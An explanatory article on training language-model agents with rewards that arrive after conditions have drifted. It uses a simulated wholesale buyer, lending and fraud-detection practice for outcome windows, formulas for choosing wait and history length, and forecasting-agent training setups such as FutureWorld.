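# Training AI agents on outcomes that arrive after the world has changed

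## What changes when the reward comes late

Outcome-based training changes a model's behaviour by rewarding the final result of its actions, not the steps it took. Developers use it on language models that work as agents, programs that read information, act through software tools, see what happened and act again. A coding agent can get its reward as soon as the finished program passes its tests, but many results people care about take far longer. A quarter's profit is known after three months, and a lender may wait a year or more to see whether a borrower repays. Reward delay is the time between an action and its reward. If prices, customers or competitors change during the delay, the trainer rewards the agent for what worked under conditions that no longer exist.

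### A buyer for a wholesaler

An AI agent might buy fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) simulates a similar business. Each morning the agent reads the stock records and the suppliers' quotes and decides how much to order. When it orders too little, a restaurant that asked for ten crates of tomatoes gets seven. The restaurant may not complain, but some weeks later it moves part of its business to another supplier. By then the agent's records show only that the restaurant orders less than it did.

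The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is the model with a given set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: what the agent saw, what it did, and the reward it got. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a trajectory as an alternating sequence of observations and actions with a single reward at the end. The buyer's trajectory is ninety mornings of records and orders, and its reward is the profit for the quarter.

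In each round of training, the agent makes several attempts, the trainer scores each one, and an update changes the weights so that actions from the better attempts become more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) judge each attempt by its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts at the same quarter earn $9,000, $3,000, nothing and nothing. The first beats the average of the other three by $8,000, the second equals it, and the last two fall $4,000 short. The update therefore makes the actions in the first attempt more probable and those in the last two less probable, while the second attempt has no effect.

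The agents in that experiment operated simulated consumer apps such as email and payments. They made six attempts at each task, and the reward was the fraction of automatic checks that the result passed. After training on only 24 scenarios, a model with 32 billion weights outperformed OpenAI's o1, a much larger model from the same period, by nine percentage points. The wholesaler's trainer has a harder job because a real business goes through each quarter only once, so four attempts at the same quarter are possible only in a simulator.

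### Three kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the situations an agent meets, in how often outcomes occur, or in which actions lead to which outcomes. Statisticians distinguish these by which probability has changed. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) calls a change in P(x) covariate shift, a change in P(y) label shift and a change in P(y | x) concept drift, where x is the situation and y is the outcome. It adds that the three rarely occur alone. These definitions come from work on models that only predict. An agent also acts, so the last probability becomes P(y | x, a), the chance of an outcome given the situation and the action a.

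The buying agent faces drift in situations when, for example, the wholesaler signs up hospital kitchens, which order in bulk and a week ahead. *Characterizing Concept Drift*, a 2015 paper, describes a similar case, in which the demographics of a business's customers change. What the agent learned about restaurants is still true, because they react to a missing crate exactly as before, but it has learned very little about hospitals.

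Another kind of drift is in the base rate, P(y), which is how often an outcome occurs overall. For example, a recession closes restaurants, and twice as many customers leave each month whether or not the buyer shipped in full. P(y) is an average over situations and actions, so it moves only when something in that average changes. Base-rate drift still deserves its own name because it misleads people who read the scores. Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that accuracy and precision change with the frequency of an outcome even when a classifier separates the cases just as well, which can set off false drift alarms. The wholesaler's trainer could similarly blame the policy for the effects of a bad market.

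Then a competitor opens nearby with same-day delivery, and a restaurant that used to put up with three missing crates now switches suppliers within two weeks. This is drift in the link between action and outcome, and it does the most direct harm because what the agent learned is no longer true. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for touching an object and later punished for touching it. Training that robot further on the old records would only make it worse.

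How fast a model's performance declines as the world changes depends partly on the features it relies on. Holzinger and Colletti trained image and text models on all data up to a cut-off date and tested them on later periods. The designs that scored best within the training period also declined fastest after it, because they relied on specific features that changed quickly. Pretrained models with frozen weights declined more gradually. None of these models took actions, so the result applies to agents only by analogy. An agent rewarded for a quarter's profit can learn that a particular hotel never minds a short delivery on a Tuesday, or that customers who run short look elsewhere, and the first lesson is likely to go out of date sooner.

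### What a late-rewarded learner optimises

Let J(π, t) stand for the expected reward of policy π in the world of day t, that is, its reward averaged over everything that might happen. Suppose every reward takes D days to arrive. On day t the newest rewards then belong to actions that the agent took on day t − D. So:

- training raises J(π, t − D);
- the agent, when it acts, earns J(π, t).

Reward staleness is the gap between what an action earned when the agent took it and what it would earn now. In an invented example, covering a shortage with an emergency purchase costs $300, and a restaurant's future business is worth $5,000. In April, 2% of short-shipped restaurants leave, so short-shipping saves $300 at an expected cost of $100, a net gain of $200. At the start of May the competitor opens and the share rises to 10%, which raises the expected cost to $500 and turns the gain into a net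 loss of $200. With a delay of sixty days, the first results from May reach the trainer at the end of June. Until then, every update pushes the agent towards short-shipping based on a reward that is stale by $400.

Staleness does this damage only when it changes which action looks best. If a rent increase took $400 off the result of every action, the best order in April would still be the best order in June. If no policy's expected reward changed by more than ε during the delay, the policy that was best on day t − D has an expected reward at most 2ε below that of today's best policy, because the first may have fallen by ε while the second rose by ε.

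*Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) describes the effect of delay in a simpler setting, the bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses from the same few actions and sees the reward for each choice. The learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with choosing the best action every time. If the world doesn't change and rewards are random draws, a constant delay of D rounds adds regret proportional to D only once, however long the learning continues. If the world changes abruptly, each change adds that regret again. In the extreme case, the world changes every D rounds, so feedback is obsolete when it arrives. Over T rounds there are T/D changes, each adding regret proportional to D, so the total is proportional to T and no learning is possible.

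By the same calculation, a sixty-day delay and three such changes a year would leave the buyer acting on outdated results for about half the year. That is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that nothing from before a change remains useful, and a new competitor does not affect how fast lettuce wilts. Still, the effect of a delay depends on how long it is relative to the time between changes.

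Outcome-based training is a form of reinforcement learning, and the usual theory of reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty by assuming that the environment behaves the same way over time. The theory describes an environment by the probability of the next state and reward, given the present state and action. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the environment as stationary if that distribution stays the same over time, and training environments normally have to meet this condition. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds a related assumption, that neither the tasks nor the environment's behaviour depends on the weights being trained. Both assumptions hold in a coding sandbox that resets after each attempt, but they fail in the wholesaler's market. There, the same order from the same records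 earns different amounts in April and June, and the customers in June are the ones that April's policy kept.

In theory, a trainer could restore stationarity by adding the competitor, the economy and the date to the state description. But the agent can't observe most of that information, and a state that includes the date never recurs. Trainers can often ignore nonstationarity when rewards are immediate, because the world hardly changes between the action and the update, but they can't rely on that when the reward takes two months to arrive.

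### Long trajectories, late rewards and old policies

Researchers call a reward "delayed" when it comes after many steps and also when it comes after a long time. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses "sparse and delayed" for rewards that come only after many steps, and lists changing environments as a separate difficulty. Such a reward may arrive a second after the last step, but it is still hard to work out which step earned it, a problem called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agents' trajectories commonly run from ten to over a hundred turns, and that in one set-up for software tasks they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). With one reward for the whole trajectory, a wrong tool call at turn three gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after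 it. Likewise, if the buyer is rewarded for a profitable quarter, its decisions on all ninety mornings get the same credit, including the decision to short its best customer.

A late reward can also follow a short trajectory. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents search the web, estimate the probability that an event will happen, and get their reward a day later, once the outcome is public. Credit only has to be divided among a few steps, and dividing it better would not shorten the wait, which comes from the event. The wholesale buyer has both a long trajectory and a late reward.

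Policy staleness is the gap between the version of the agent that acted and the version the trainer is now updating, and it arises even where the world never changes. To keep expensive hardware busy, trainers often let some machines generate attempts while another updates the weights, so an attempt can be several versions old by the time the trainer uses it. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which an update to version 8 draws on attempts by versions 5 and 7, which lag by three updates and one. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) varied the maximum lag while training a model on mathematics. Larger lags slowed early learning, most clearly when the maximum was eight updates, the largest they tried. Reward staleness did not contribute to the slowdown, because the answer to a mathematics problem does not go out of date.

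A standard correction for policy staleness is to weight an old action by the probability that the current policy would choose it, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Chen and colleagues show that this ratio, taken over a whole trajectory, contains only the agent's own tokens. The environment's responses drop out because the same environment would respond to either policy in the same way.

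If the world has changed since, they do not drop out. The correct weight would then need a further factor for every observation o that followed a history h and an action a:

P(o | h, a, t) / P(o | h, a, t − D)

The reward needs a similar adjustment, but the trainer cannot yet estimate its numerator, which depends on results that have not arrived. So a trainer can correct fully for policy staleness and still train on the wrong reward. For example, the policy ratio may show that today's buyer would short-ship twice as often as April's, but it does not measure what short-shipping earns in June.

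In practice, late rewards tend to cause policy staleness. A trainer who waits sixty days for rewards and updates the agent daily is training on attempts from sixty versions ago. That is far more than the eight versions in the mathematics experiment, though one update may change an agent much more than another. Freezing the agent during the wait removes the policy staleness, but the rewards still go stale.

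### Why look at fraud and credit, and where the comparison fails

Banks have dealt with late outcomes for decades while conditions changed around them. A bank has to accept or refuse a card payment at once and finds out later whether it was fraudulent. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) defines the delay as the time between a case arriving and its true label arriving, and puts it at days or weeks for card fraud. Chargebacks, which reverse payments that customers have disputed, can arrive months after the payment, according to *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payments company Ant International. Defaults are slow too, since a borrower has to miss payments before a lender can record a default.

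Both fields change before the outcomes arrive. Recessions change who repays, and fraudsters deliberately change their methods. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who exploit the wait for labels, adapting their methods while their payments still statistically resemble legitimate ones. Confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, addresses late labels and changing behaviour together, so anyone training the wholesale buyer can start with methods built for both.

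But those methods assume that each case involves one decision. Amekoe and colleagues score only a model's first prediction, because making several predictions on the same case isn't feasible in fraud detection and online credit scoring. When a chargeback arrives, there is only one decision to revise. But a restaurant that leaves the wholesaler may have had a dozen short deliveries, or it may have closed for unrelated reasons.

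An agent's actions also change what it sees next. This happens to some extent in credit, where lenders observe repayment only from the applicants they accept, but their decisions mostly don't affect who applies next. The buyer's decisions affect its data more. If it runs out of tomatoes, it records no tomato sales, takes demand to be low and orders fewer. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) covers bandit theory's versions of these two cases: restless bandits, whose rewards change independently of the learner, and rested bandits, whose rewards change because of its actions. Fraudsters who adapt to a bank's model fall somewhere in between. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* explains that as an agent learns, it acts differently and so observes different things, even in an unchanging environment. A drift alarm designed for a bank could therefore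 go off because the buyer had improved.

The last difference is how far an outdated lesson can spread. A fraud model only scores payments, but a language model uses the same weights for every task, so training on one task can alter how it handles others. The agents that Chen and colleagues trained on 24 scenarios also improved on held-out tasks, some involving apps absent from training. They had learned general habits, such as consulting an app's documentation about 60% more often. These habits were good ones and the new tasks resembled the old, and the experiment did not test whether outdated habits carry over as readily. If they do, a buyer that learned in April that small customers put up with shortages might apply that lesson in June to another company's customers or to an understaffed support desk, where the mistake would never show up in the wholesaler's sales records.

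## Choosing how long to wait and how far back to look

The wholesaler's trainer has to decide when a delivery that drew no complaint counts as harmless. The restaurant may leave after two weeks or after ten, and until it does, its records look like those of a restaurant that will stay. Trainers therefore set an outcome window, the time they wait before treating a result as final. FutureWorld always uses a one-day window, but the wholesaler's trainer has no such fixed date, so he or she has to choose a window and then decide how many weeks of settled results to train on. Lenders and fraud teams routinely make both choices.

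### How lenders set the window

A credit scorecard is a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. To build one, a lender has to label every past loan good or bad, which means choosing how late a payment must be before the loan counts as bad and how many months to watch for it. The Basel rules for banks, published by the Bank for International Settlements, define default as more than 90 days past due and let national supervisors extend that to 180 days for some retail loans. Choy and Ma (2011), in *A Markov Chain approach to determine the optimal performance period*, give 12 months as the accepted watching period under the Basel rules of the time, but object that mortgages take much longer to go bad. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) gives 18 to 24 months as usual. The Fed's own model used 18 months, and VantageScore, which the three national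 credit bureaus developed together, used 24.

To choose how long to wait, analysts group loans by the month they were made. For each group, they plot the share of borrowers who have ever fallen, say, 30 days behind against the number of months since lending. The curve climbs steeply, then levels off once most of the borrowers who will fall behind have done so. The window should end at about that point. Maturity is the share of eventual results that have arrived by a given time after the action, so here it is the curve's height at each month divided by its final height.

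Choy and Ma drew one simulated chart in which the curves for all the lending months level off together, and a second, more realistic one in which each curve levels off at a different point and some hardly level off at all. They preferred to calculate the average time an account takes to become seriously late, using its monthly moves between stages of arrears. On one lender's data, after they excluded customers who were never late, accounts took an average of 15.3 months to reach 60 days past due. They set the window at 15 months, compared with 12 under the conventional method. However, if the times follow an exponential distribution, waiting for the average time catches only 63% of the bad outcomes.

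Drift makes the curves harder to interpret. *The loss optimisation of loan recovery decision times using forecast cash flows* (2020) gives the example of a lender who sees few late borrowers catching up on their payments. The window may be too short, the borrowers may be riskier, or the market may have changed, and the lender cannot tell which without further analysis.

The wholesaler's trainer can draw the same kind of curve by grouping short deliveries by week and plotting the share of affected restaurants that have since cut their orders. A bad outcome is harder to define here than in lending, because loans have due dates, while a restaurant can start buying elsewhere without telling the wholesaler. The trainer has to choose a rule, such as orders down by a third for four weeks running, which delays every report by four weeks.

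### How fraud teams set it

Fraud teams mostly infer that a purchase was legitimate from the absence of a chargeback. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes Microsoft's fraud control system, in which every purchase starts with its fraud flag set to "false" and the flag changes only if a chargeback arrives. Earlier research at the company had put the longest delay at 12 weeks, so the team treated older purchases as mature. Card networks allow longer. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* lists a limit of 120 days for every type of fraud dispute. For goods that never arrive because the merchant has gone bankrupt, Visa's *updates and clarifications to dispute rule language* describes a limit of 120 days after the expected delivery, up to 540 days after the transaction. A team that waited for the last possible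 dispute would be training on purchases from about a year and a half ago.

Li and colleagues found that training only on mature data produces an out-of-date policy, and that recent data are misleading while reports are still missing. So they combined the four latest mature weeks with the chargebacks received so far on purchases made two weeks earlier. For ten weeks they predicted, among other things, how often banks would approve purchases that later proved fraudulent, and they checked the predictions 12 weeks later. All five learning methods they compared used both kinds of data, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the recent counts added.

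A single window for all cases may also suit few of them. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) gives an example in which banks eventually report 4,000 frauds, but 1,500 of the reports have not matured when training starts. The delay varies with the bank, the type of transaction and the country, and fraudsters who know this can concentrate on the slowest segments. An agent can do something similar without knowing about the delays. If hotels on yearly contracts take longer to leave than cafés that order daily, a window that suits the cafés will reward the buyer for sending its short deliveries to hotels.

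### Too short and too long

In the earlier example, a short delivery saves $300 but, once the competitor has opened, costs an average of $500 in lost business, so the agent should stop making them. Suppose that departures show up in the records after an exponentially distributed time with a mean of four weeks. The share recorded within a window of W weeks is 1 − e^(−W/4), and the recorded cost is $500 times that share. This cost stays below $300 for any window shorter than 4 ln 2.5, or about 3.7 weeks. A trainer with a three-week window would therefore keep rewarding short deliveries indefinitely, even if the market had stopped changing, and more data would only reinforce the error.

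A 26-week window avoids that mistake but leaves the rewards out of date for longer. If the competitor opens at the start of May, the trainer keeps rewarding short deliveries until the end of October based on what they earned before the competitor opened.

### The best wait

In a simple model of this tradeoff, a share p of actions now have bad outcomes, and that share has been rising by v a week. Reports of bad outcomes arrive after an exponentially distributed delay with a mean of τ weeks, and the trainer counts an action as a success if no report has arrived. The trainer waits W weeks before using an action and uses M weeks of history, so the actions in the training data are between W and W + M weeks old, with an average age of W + M/2 weeks.

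The trainer then underestimates the present rate for two reasons. A share e^(−W/τ) of the bad outcomes has not been reported when the window closes, which lowers the measured rate by about p·e^(−W/τ). And the rate was lower when the agent acted, by v·(W + M/2) on average. Together:

underestimate ≈ p·e^(−W/τ) + v·(W + M/2)

One more week of waiting reduces the first part by about (p/τ)·e^(−W/τ) and increases the second by v. The underestimate is smallest where these are equal, which gives:

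W = τ ln(p/(vτ))

Take p = 0.10, τ = 4 weeks and v = 0.002, so that the rate rises by a fifth of a percentage point a week. The best wait is 4 ln 12.5, or about ten weeks. With twelve weeks of history, the errors in percentage points are:

| Wait (weeks) | From missing reports | From old data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

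Even at the best wait, the trainer measures about 6% when the true rate is 10%. The exact wait matters little, which helps because nobody knows v in advance. Any wait from seven to fourteen weeks comes within about a third of a point of the minimum.

If the rate rises ten times as fast, at v = 0.02, the formula gives a wait of 4 ln 1.25, or 0.9 weeks, when only a fifth of the reports have arrived. The formula is also rough here because it adds the two errors and ignores their overlap, which is much larger than in the slow case. Some of the outcomes it counts as unreported did not happen in the older data at all. An exact calculation with one week of history gives a best wait of about two weeks, at which point the trainer measures a rate of 2% when the true rate is 10%.

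When vτ reaches p, the logarithm falls to zero and the formula gives a best wait of zero. With these numbers that happens at v = 0.025, when the bad outcome almost never occurred four weeks ago. A trainer can't use a wait of zero, because no reports have come in on the day of the action and the measured rate would be zero. In practice no window gives a usable estimate in such a market, so the trainer needs a faster measure, such as a proxy, an early signal used in place of the final outcome.

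The answer also depends on the direction of drift. If the bad outcome is becoming rarer, old data make its estimated rate too high, which partly offsets the undercount from missing reports. With p = 0.10, v = 0.002 and twelve weeks of history, the two errors cancel completely when the wait is about six weeks. This coincidence doesn't justify choosing six weeks, because the estimate from the same window would be well off if the drift reversed.

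A trainer who knows the maturity curve can instead divide the count of bad outcomes by the share that should have arrived. On average, this removes the error from missing reports and leaves only the error from old data, which favours a short wait. But after one week only 22% of reports are in, so the trainer multiplies the count by 4.5, and the sampling error roughly doubles. The corrected count will also be too low if reports start arriving more slowly.

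Experiments support the general idea that delay does more harm in a changing world, but they give less clear evidence that the harm depends on the ratio of the delay to the speed of the change. In *When Does Oversampling Help?*, Awad and Sengar (2026) simulated streams of 100,000 cases in which the right answers changed halfway through, either suddenly or gradually over 10,000 cases. They delayed the labels by 2,500, 10,000 or 20,000 cases. For nearly every method, predictions made when a case arrived got worse as the delay grew. But they used the same delays for sudden and gradual changes and saw no clear difference between the two, so the experiment did not cleanly test the effect of the ratio.

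### How much history to use

In the formula, the length of the history, M, doesn't affect the best wait, and a shorter history always reduces the underestimate. A longer history, however, reduces sampling error. If the agent makes n short deliveries a week, the standard error of the measured rate is about √(p(1 − p)/(nM)). Doubling M cuts this error by 29% but doubles the part of the underestimate that comes from M.

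Minimising the sum of the two squared errors gives a rough answer for the slow case. The best length of history is about four weeks at 100 short deliveries a week and about eleven weeks at ten a week.

A lender has results from thousands of loans, but an AI buyer rewarded for quarterly profit produces only one result every three months. Five years of history would yield twenty results, most of them from market conditions that no longer hold. The trainer therefore has good reason to reward smaller units, such as the eventual effect of each delivery, even though it is harder to tell what each delivery caused.

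Under the BIS rules, banks must estimate default probability from at least five years of data that include a mix of good and bad years. The economic conditions behind the data must also be relevant to current and foreseeable conditions. These requirements can conflict, and banks must add a larger margin of caution when their data are less satisfactory. This cautious, long-term approach suits a bank that needs enough capital to survive the next recession. But an agent placing an order today needs the current rate, and an average over good and bad years could be wrong in both kinds of year.

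### When waiting uses up the data

A trainer who waits longer can keep M the same by using older records, if they exist. A new agent has no older records, so every week of waiting leaves fewer results to train on. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) proves that even then, some waiting can be better than using labels immediately.

The dimension in the title measures how many examples a learner needs when some labels arrive late or not at all. It equals d/η(W), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is, and η(W) is the share of the information about the labels that reaches the learner within the window. Some of that information comes from silence, since somebody who hasn't bought anything a week after clicking on an ad is less likely to buy at all. In a simulation where half the labels arrived in time, informative silence cut the number of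 examples needed to get within 0.01 of the best possible error rate from 3,200 to 1,600. When the learner treated silence as a "no", its error stayed about 0.025 above the best possible, even with 6,400 examples.

The theorem about waiting rests on two assumptions. Data collection ends at a fixed time T, so a wait of W leaves n(1 − W/T) of the n examples. And a label read after W is wrong with probability ν₀e^(−βW), which starts below one half and falls the longer the learner waits. The excess error is then at most:

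C₁ν₀²e^(−2βW) + C₂d/(n(1 − W/T))

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term falls as W increases, and the second grows without limit as W approaches T. If labels start out noisy, improve quickly and are plentiful, the sum is smallest at an intermediate W. The model has no drift, so this reason to limit the wait is separate from stale data.

The argument minimises an upper limit on the error, which may not minimise the error itself. Gaikwad's simulation is more direct evidence, though it builds in the same assumptions. The excess error fell from 0.068 with no wait to almost zero at a wait of 6, then rose again. In a log of about 16 million advertisement clicks from the company Criteo, longer waits kept helping, up to the maximum of 30 days. Waiting loses no examples when the log is already complete, so the Criteo test could not have shown the rise. The wholesaler's trainer has to deploy something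 by a certain date, which is closer to the situation in the simulation.

### Forgetting gradually or all at once

With a sliding window, the trainer weights the latest M weeks of settled results equally and drops everything older. With decaying weights, the trainer keeps every result but halves its weight every h weeks. The two methods are easy to compare when their data have the same average age. A twelve-week window then matches a half-life of about 4.2 weeks, and if results arrive at a steady rate, the sampling error is also the same.

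A sliding window and decaying weights respond differently to a sudden change. In the short-delivery example, the action stops being worthwhile once more than 6% of restaurants leave, which is midway between the old rate of 2% and the new rate of 10%. The agent therefore starts learning this when results from the new market carry half the weight. With a ten-week wait, and ignoring the few reports still missing, that takes 16 weeks with the sliding window and about 14 with decaying weights. However, the sliding window has dropped all results from the old market after 22 weeks, when decaying weights still give them 14% of the total weight. Decaying weights suit a market that keeps shifting slightly, while a sliding window is better where old results could do real damage.

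This comparison assumes that the trainer builds the model from scratch each time, as lenders can with a scorecard. A language model agent usually continues training from its current weights. Dropping last year's results from the data doesn't remove what the model learned from them, so training on new rewards has to undo it. To get a true sliding window, the trainer has to retrain from a version of the model that hadn't been trained on those results, which takes more compute.

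The third option is to keep a long history while conditions are stable and retrain when a detector signals a change. The long history keeps sampling error low, and the trainer can discard data from the old market in one step. Late outcomes make this option less effective because most detectors rely on knowing which predictions were right. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) shows that delayed labels prolong the periods after a change in which a binary classifier is right less than half the time. *DT-GOL* (2026) adds that methods that adapt continuously also perform worse, because they lack up-to-date labels.

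Detectors also trigger too readily. In one test in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a binary rule retrained 510 times over 30 runs before the experimenters introduced the first change. A rule that could also raise an alert or return to an earlier model retrained 60 times. Some of those early retrains may have been justified, because the underlying data were already drifting. Removing the label delay improved results on one group of streams but made them much worse on another, a set of insect data.

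For the wholesaler, a detector that relies on settled results can't react to the competitor until at least ten weeks after the competitor opens. By then, the trainer has perhaps a week or two of results from the new market. Retraining on those alone would make the buyer's policy very noisy, and adding older results would teach it again that short deliveries are profitable.

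## Storing actions and rewarding them later

Whatever window trainers choose, they have to record each action, match it with its result later, and then update an agent that has probably changed in the meantime. Standard training software is designed to receive a reward as soon as an attempt ends. To train forecasting agents in FutureWorld, Han and colleagues therefore modified an existing training program to save unfinished trajectories and fill in their rewards later.

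### A day in FutureWorld

Every day the system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to check. About 2,000 usually remain, and the system keeps 500 of them, balanced across subjects.

At 20:00 the agent gets the 500 questions, which should all resolve the next day, and makes four separate attempts at each one. In every attempt it has to search the web at least once, and it finishes by giving a probability p that the event will happen. The system stores the question, the time, the searches and their results, and the final probability. At 20:30 the next evening it looks up what happened, and discards the questions whose outcomes it can't find. For the rest, it sets z to 1 if the event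 happened and 0 if it didn't, and calculates the reward:

r = −(p − z)²

This is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, with the sign reversed. The average reward is highest when p equals the true chance of the event, so exaggerating lowers it. An attempt without a valid probability gets −1, the same as a forecast that was certain and wrong.

The trainer then compares the four attempts at each question. Suppose the forecasts were 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and the event happened. The rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.25 and −0.01, with an average of −0.315. The last two attempts scored above the average, so the update favours their searches and reasoning, mainly those in the fourth. It skips the text returned by the search engine because the agent didn't write it. If the event was a surprise, all four rewards are low, and only the differences between them affect the update. FutureWorld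 can make four attempts at one event because forecasting an event, such as the weather in Dallas, doesn't affect it.

On this timetable, the agent answers each evening's questions half an hour before the previous evening's results arrive, so its forecasts are always one round of training behind.

Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion weights, for eight days. They saved a version of each model every day and tested all the versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days. The Brier score and calibration (how closely an agent's probabilities match how often the events happen) also improved. The trained models also did better on a separate daily benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, and in some cases beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

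The experiment shows that the loop works, but it is weak evidence about learning in a changing world. The later versions had trained for longer and on more recent events, and a test on a single day can't separate the two advantages. The world also changes little in eight days. Agents could visit prediction markets, where people bet on events, so some of the improvement may have come from copying the odds.

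### Questions with known answers

A trainer can avoid the wait by using past events that happened after the cut-off date of the language model's training data. The trainer asks the model about one of these events, provides only information from before the event, and gives the reward immediately.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-weight model this way on 10,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. In a second experiment they added 100,000 machine-written questions. They tested the result on 1,265 later questions using the Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The average of seven forecasts from the trained model scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices.

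They also found a problem with the usual group update, which divides the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the four forecasts are 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and the event happens. The rewards differ by at most 0.0015, but the division makes these differences as large as those between a good forecast and a terrible one. Training then pushes forecasts to the extremes. The model put 39.3% of its forecasts in the top or bottom tenth of the scale with the division, and 7.9% without it.

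*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (Thinking Machines, March 2026) describes how Jeen, Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This was marginally above the best general models they tested. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 27%.

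Turtel's 2025 experiment and Mantic's both collected the background information before training, so the models never learned to search for it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the agent search during training, on 2,113 resolved questions. Training mainly improved the agent's calibration, reducing its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. It also reduced the number of searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25. The agent's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than the 0.256 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%, and well behind the market prices' 0.189. The questions were hard, because Afifi and colleagues had left out those whose market prices implied a nearly certain answer.

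When the answer already exists, it can leak into training. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages and lines dated after the forecast, and had a language model check whatever was left. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a stored collection of news instead of the live web. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a question asks whether something will happen by December and the question resolves by June, the answer is probably yes. Turtel and Franklin's team therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

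They also showed the model each training question only once, in date order, because by a second pass it would already have learned from later outcomes. All their test questions came after the last training outcome. Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. Mantic's model had not seen the test questions, but it may have learned from related events that happened during or after the tournament.

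*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a stricter approach that uses only questions that resolve after training. The agent can't find the answers by searching, but the trainer can't use them to compute rewards either, so the reward comes from another language model's ratings of the agent's work.

Old questions can also teach outdated base rates. In the tournament before Mantic's test, 18.8% of the equivalent questions resolved yes. Answering 18.8% to every question in the test would have required no knowledge of the events and scored 22.3, more than half the untrained model's score. On Mantic's logarithmic scale, the same answer would score zero if a third of the questions resolved yes, and below zero if more did. An agent that has learned to give low probabilities can therefore appear skilled until the mix of questions changes.

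Once an event has happened, a trainer can score any forecast of it. The wholesaler's trainer can't use old sales records the same way, because they show only what followed the orders somebody placed, not what a different order would have earned.

### What to record when the agent acts

A trainer who waits for results has to decide in advance what to store, because much of it will be gone or changed by the time the results arrive. For the buying agent, a useful record would contain:

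| Item | Example | Reason to store it at once |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent saw | That morning's stock records and quotes | Staff may correct the records later |
| Tool results | The text of a supplier's price page | The page will change |
| Model version | Version 212, then 213 halfway through | An update can arrive during a long attempt |
| Action probabilities | The probability of each token in the order | Later calculations can give different numbers |
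| Due date and source | This restaurant's orders on 14 July | A departure may produce no message |
| Conditions at the time | Date, prices, known competitors | The trainer may need to separate old markets from new |

FutureWorld stores each question with its expected resolution time and the website to check. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores the probability of each token as the agent generates it, because the program that runs the agent and the program that trains it may calculate different probabilities even for the same model. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) attributes such differences to rounding, software details and, in models that send each token through only some of their weights, the choice of those weights. A trainer who recalculates the probabilities two months later would mistake these differences for changes in the agent.

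The trainer should also record how the software chose among the tokens, because some programs exclude unlikely tokens altogether. The agent then never takes certain actions, and the trainer can't later work out from its records what reward those actions would have received.

### Correcting for an agent that has changed

When a result comes from actions taken by an older version of the agent, the usual correction is to weight each action by its importance ratio, which is the current policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's.

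Each action also affects which situations come next, so to correct for a whole trajectory, the trainer has to multiply the ratios of all its steps. If the current policy is 5% more likely to take each step, the ratio after 100 steps is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. If it is 5% less likely, the ratio is about 0.006. The first trajectory would count more than 20,000 times as much as the second.

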